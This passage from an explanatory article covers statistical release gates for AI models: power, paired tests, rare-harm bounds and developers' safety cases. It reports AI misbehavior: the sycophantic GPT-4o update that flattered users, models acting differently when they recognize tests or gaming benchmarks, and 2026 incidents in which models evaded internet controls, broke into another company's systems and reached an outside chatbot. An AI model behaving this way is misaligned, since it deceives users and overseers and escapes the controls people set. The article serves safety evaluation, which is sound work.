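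Manual review changes this comparison. With 200 cases, the decision-grade profile sent 42% of the worse candidates to review and blocked another 36%. It sent fewer than 1% of the better ones to review and blocked almost none. A company with good reviewers could therefore send them more candidates while delaying few improvements. The simulation did not measure how often reviewers make the right decision.

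### More power at the same error level

A team can often avoid choosing between false releases and delayed improvements by making its test more precise. In the next table, α is fixed at 5% and the candidates again gain or lose 2 points.

| Test | Average questions | Power | V, equal stakes | V, lost point costs 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1,000 | 31% | 0.12 | −0.30 |
| Paired | 1,000 | 64% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
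| Paired, variance reduced by 20% | 1,000 | 72% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Paired, borderline tests extended | 1,110 | 82% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Paired, twice as many questions | 2,000 | 88% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Pairing the models' results on each question is the easiest improvement when both can answer the same questions. AGO treats the two versions' results as independent even when they share test cases. Its developers consider this cautious, but it also wastes statistical power, and they list a paired comparison as future work.

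In a live test, where pairing isn't possible, a company can use a method called CUPED to reduce variance by adjusting for how customers behaved before the test. If one group happened to start with more active customers, the adjustment removes much of that difference. Kessler notes that such methods can reduce variance by more than 20%, which is as useful as adding 25% more customers.

The team can also collect extra data only where it is likely to matter. Kohavi and Chen propose extending selected experiments in *False Positives in A/B Tests* (2024), which they say reduces false positives and raises power with a small increase in running time. For the chatbot, suppose the company rejects a candidate if its estimated gain is negative after 1,000 questions and releases it if the gain is above 1.96 points. Otherwise, it adds another 1,000 questions and requires a combined estimate of at least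 1.39 points. Each of the two tests has an error level of 2.5%, so the total is at most 5%. About 11% of candidates need the second set, and power rises from 64% to 82%.

Better measurement can help as much as more data. In AGO's tests on 1,200 answers, the low-cost judge gpt-4.1-nano scored a supported answer above an unsupported one about 60% of the time, compared with 78% for gpt-4o and 50% for guessing. The results from gpt-4.1-nano were always correctly formatted, so the team would not have noticed the problem without checking its scores against reference labels.

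Proxy metrics can also make a test more sensitive, but Chou and colleagues warn that a proxy may respond to changes that don't improve the real goal. Clickbait, for example, raises clicks without making customers more likely to stay.

Stronger candidates raise the value of every gate. If 40% of the chatbot's candidates were good instead of 20%, the paired 5% gate would be worth twice as much, with no change to the test. Filtering candidates on development data can raise the share of good ones, but a poor filter also discards good candidates. Azevedo and colleagues found that Bing could run 20% more experiments just by removing its existing filters, and they expected the extra tests to be worthwhile. A team can check its filter by occasionally testing a few candidates it would have discarded.

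Larger tests also take longer. Suppose testing every candidate on a second thousand questions delays each release by two weeks. If a release would otherwise be in use for a year, the delay removes about 4% of its benefit, and the larger test is still worth 0.34 points per candidate, compared with 0.26 for the smaller one. If the release would otherwise be in use for only seven weeks, the two tests are worth about the same.

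*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proposes reporting this kind of break-even point with each result. Its "A-value" is the highest cost at which collecting more evidence is worthwhile, under a rule that minimizes the worst-case regret. If two tests give the same p-value, the more precise one has the lower A-value, because less is at stake in the remaining uncertainty. A release team could use the same reasoning to decide which borderline candidates to test for another week.

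## Which harmful releases can still pass?

A stricter α or a larger test reduces mistakes about the scores a gate measures, but it does nothing about harm those scores miss. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, passed OpenAI's checks although it made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the problem.

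### The GPT-4o update

In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which appeared on May 2, the company explained how it reviews such updates. Staff test many small changes to training separately, then combine them in one model. That model goes through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations score it on fixed datasets for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
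- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to it.
- Safety evaluations can block a launch. They focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.
- Small A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

The April update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

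The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

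OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process. Problems such as deception, hallucination and personality could now block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. The company also promised to give spot checks more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, let volunteers try some models before launch, and explain the known limitations of each update.

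OpenAI reports no confidence bounds in this account, so outsiders can't tell how precise the A/B results were. But a tighter bound on the same metrics would not have caught the fault, because if users prefer the flattering answers, more data makes the update more likely to pass. Suppose the update truly raised the share of thumbs-up ratings by 1 percentage point. A lower-bound gate at α = 5% would pass it 26% of the time with a standard error of 1 point, and more than 99.9% of the time with a standard error of 0.2 points.

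OpenAI also trained the model on user ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it, so any tendency of users to reward flattery could raise the score in both training and evaluation.

Giving testers a veto is a reasonable response. Like any extra condition for release, a veto can't make a harmful release more likely, but it will stop some good candidates. If testers wrongly object to one good candidate in ten, regardless of its score, the power of the chatbot company's 5% gate falls from 64% to about 58%.

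Once someone has named the behavior, a team can measure it directly and make it a guardrail metric. For example, the team could write 1,000 prompts in which the user states a false belief and count how often each version agrees. A rise from 10% to 20% would be more than six standard errors, even without pairing. The team could easily have collected enough data to detect a change of that size, but someone first had to think of testing for it.

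### When the population changes

A lower bound applies only to the population that supplied the test questions, and that population can change after the test. Suppose the chatbot's candidate is 3 points better than the incumbent on billing questions and 5 points worse on technical ones. If 80% of questions are about billing, its true gain is 1.4 points. Then the company launches a new product, and half of the questions are now technical. The candidate is now 1 point worse than the incumbent, even though the bound was correct for the original mix of questions.

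Testing the two kinds of question separately would have prevented this. If a candidate's loss is within the tolerance on every slice, it is also within the tolerance for any mix of those slices, because the average loss can't exceed the largest slice loss. Slice tests therefore protect against changes in the mix as well as harm to one group.

Release gates don't protect against new kinds of questions. If different questions replace a share η of the original ones, the true gain can fall by as much as 2η, because each replacement could turn a win for the candidate into a loss. In the worst case, replacing 0.2% of the questions reduces a lower bound of 0.4 percentage points to zero. Real changes are rarely that unfavorable, but a small certified gain leaves little room for any change. Medical software has the same problem when patient populations shift.

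An AI model can also behave differently in a test than in real use because it recognizes the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses dangers from the company's own models, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes test conversations, adding more of them makes the estimate of its test behavior more precise without improving the estimate of its behavior in real use.

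### Effects that the release causes

Some harm appears only after people respond to the new version. OpenAI said that in the GPT-4o update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

Suppose the chatbot decides on refunds, and 2% of requests are dishonest. The incumbent decides correctly on 90% of honest requests and 80% of dishonest ones. The candidate is more generous and gets 95% of the honest requests right, but only 20% of the dishonest ones. Its overall accuracy is 93.5%, compared with 89.8% for the incumbent, so a large A/B test would pass it. After the release, word spreads that refunds are easy to get, and dishonest requests rise to 15%. The candidate's accuracy falls to 83.8%, which is 6 points lower than if the company had kept the incumbent.

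A small A/B test can't show harm that arises when customers adapt to the candidate, because few of them have yet learned how it behaves. A slow rollout might, if the company waits long enough at each stage for people to adapt.

Other effects happen to the person who received the decision, and the company may already have records of them. *Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents THEIA, an algorithm that uses such records to train classifiers whose predictions affect people's lives, such as one a bank uses to predict which clients will repay a loan. For each past client, THEIA needs the old classifier's prediction, the probability with which it made that prediction, and a measure of what happened to the client afterward.

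THEIA has the same structure as other Seldonian algorithms. It uses one part of the data to pick a classifier, reweights the outcomes in the rest, and returns the classifier only if an upper confidence bound on the average harm is within the limit. Each person gets only one prediction, so the weights don't multiply as they do over a long series of decisions.

Weber and colleagues first tested THEIA on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted whether a person would have a full-time job, and its predictions could influence decisions about financial aid. The researchers generated the later outcomes with a formula that combined the effect of the prediction with random variation that differed by race. THEIA had to ensure that neither of two racial groups fared worse on average than under the old classifier, with an error level of 10% for each group.

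In the main comparison, with 500 trials, every classifier THEIA returned met both requirements. Existing fairness methods either failed both, or failed one and met the other only occasionally. The comparison somewhat favors THEIA, because those methods were enforcing other definitions of fairness. THEIA returned a classifier 90% of the time once it had an eighth of the available data. With little data, its accuracy was about 90%, slightly below that of the other methods, but the gap closed as the data grew. When predictions had little influence on outcomes, THEIA returned a classifier less often because the effect was hard to separate from noise.

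A second experiment used financial records of 250,000 loan applicants. The researchers simulated a change in society that altered how loan decisions affected people after the old classifier was deployed. THEIA still returned no classifier that broke a requirement. This is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover such changes, and Weber and colleagues leave changing relationships between predictions and outcomes to future work. Formulas generated the outcomes in the foster-care experiment, so it can't show how the predictions would affect real young people.

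THEIA would not solve the refund problem. It treats each person's record as independent of the others, but the number of dishonest requests depends on how the chatbot has treated other customers. It also works only if someone has decided in advance which later outcomes to record.

### A judge that makes the same mistakes

A model judge can miss a candidate's errors because it makes the same errors. Suppose the company trains the candidate on answers that the judge approved, and the judge has learned an outdated returns policy. The candidate gives the old deadline on the 5% of questions about returns, while the incumbent gives the correct one. The candidate's answers to all other questions together add 2 points to overall accuracy.

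The candidate's true gain is 2 − 5, or −3 points. But the judge marks the old deadline as correct and the new one as wrong, so the measured gain is 2 + 5, or +7 points. Using several judges may not help if they were all trained on the same old web pages. Having people grade a few dozen questions on which the two models disagree would probably help.

The same doubt applies to tests of whether AI models behave as their developers intend. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has taught models to game these benchmarks. Anthropic's risk report includes a review, written by the company's own model Claude, of its misalignment assessment. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it is weak evidence against a flaw that would also affect the reviewer.

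### Harm too rare to test for

Even with the right population and a perfect judge, a test may be too small to include a rare disaster. Suppose each conversation has a probability p of causing severe harm, and the conversations are independent. The probability of seeing no harm in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean test is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

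(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To certify a failure rate below one in a million, a team needs about three million conversations with no failures.

The last column of the table assumes that each of 500 million users has one conversation a week.

| Conversations with no failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per week at that rate |
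|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 15,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 500 |

A model must be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in two million, a test of three million conversations will contain at least one failure 78% of the time. At one in ten million, the model would pass about 74% of the time. A test designed to allow one failure needs about 4.7 million conversations. If the judge detects only half of all failures, a test of three million conversations with no detected failures shows only that the rate is below two in a million, rather than one in a million.

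The rule also assumes ordinary users. Someone trying to get instructions for a weapon can keep rephrasing the request. If each attempt has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is about 63%.

Teams can reduce the number of trials by testing where harm is most likely. Suppose severe harm can occur only when a user mentions suicide, which happens in one conversation in 1,000. If 3,000 such conversations produce no severe harm, the test certifies a rate below one in 1,000 within this group, and so below one in a million overall. The overall bound assumes that severe harm never occurs in other conversations, which these 3,000 can't test.

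Estimating the benefit of a second safeguard requires a similar assumption. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, harm gets through once in a million attempts. But if the filter misses one in ten of the harmful answers that the model actually gives, perhaps because the same unusual wording causes both to fail, harm gets through once in 10,000 attempts.

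### How AI developers decide

For the most severe risks, AI developers assess a model's capabilities as well as how often it misbehaves in tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

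In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated one of its models Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

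For a capability threshold, the pessimistic estimate is the upper confidence bound, rather than the lower bound used for a gain. Suppose a developer requires strong safeguards for any model that could solve at least half of a certain class of hacking tasks, and a candidate solves 8 out of 20. The estimate is 40%, but the 95% upper bound is about 61%, so a cautious developer would add the safeguards. A developer that waited for proof that the model had crossed the threshold would be using the no-detected-harm rule, and could avoid adding safeguards by testing less.

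OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company moves models from training to public use. A summary in the Japanese press, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
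| Internal use | Employees' everyday work | Model behavior, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External use | Release to individuals and organizations | Model behavior, automatic filters and later investigation |

Before employees can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. Before a public release, OpenAI runs a wider set of evaluations, and outside testers examine the most capable models. OpenAI limits some abilities in cyber defense and the life sciences to experts it has vetted. Staged access limits who can attempt misuse, which matters because determined attackers are not a random sample of users.

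Recent incidents show why OpenAI doesn't rely on one layer. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. On September 20, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now stops such work automatically when it detects internet access, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Like the monitors companies use in live tests, these can limit the damage from a bad decision but do not show that the decision was safe.

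### Measurement and judgment

Developers increasingly want to combine such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models become more capable.

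Anthropic's risk report has a similar structure. In the section on *misalignment*, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions, the company makes eight main claims and describes its confidence in many of them in words. For example, it considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that broadly affects their behavior. The support for this claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and tests of the current models. Another claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of the important ways things could go wrong.

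Statistical bounds can support parts of such an argument. A developer could calculate a lower bound on the share of planted attacks that a monitor catches, or an upper bound on how often a model breaks a security rule in realistic tasks. These bounds can't show that the list of threats is complete, and people still have to judge whether the planted attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI's rule that risks must be "sufficiently minimized" also leaves the final decision to its leadership. Either company may calculate bounds that it doesn't publish, but its public conclusion about severe risk still depends on judgment.

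Cotra thinks the field is not yet ready for outsiders to verify companies' claims about losing control of AI. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to confidently bound the risk even for the coming months. Outsiders could at least check the result of a standard test, but an expert's overall impression gives them little to examine.

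Risk ratings expressed in words can also change without a new model crossing a fixed threshold. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the chance that its models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and attributed the change to recent security incidents involving its models.

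Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August assessment for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Even if the risk is low, doubts about the method matter for the next release, because a more capable model needs a new assessment.

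The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing. Later arrangements give outsiders more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who will examine model behavior, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

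Even with much more access, reviewers can disagree with a company about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic thinks self-improvement could become a concern once AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In August it reported that this had not yet happened, though it was less confident in this assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A pessimistic rule would treat a threshold as crossed whenever a crossing is plausible.

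Readers can't easily settle the question themselves. METR could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might still have disagreed if they had seen it.
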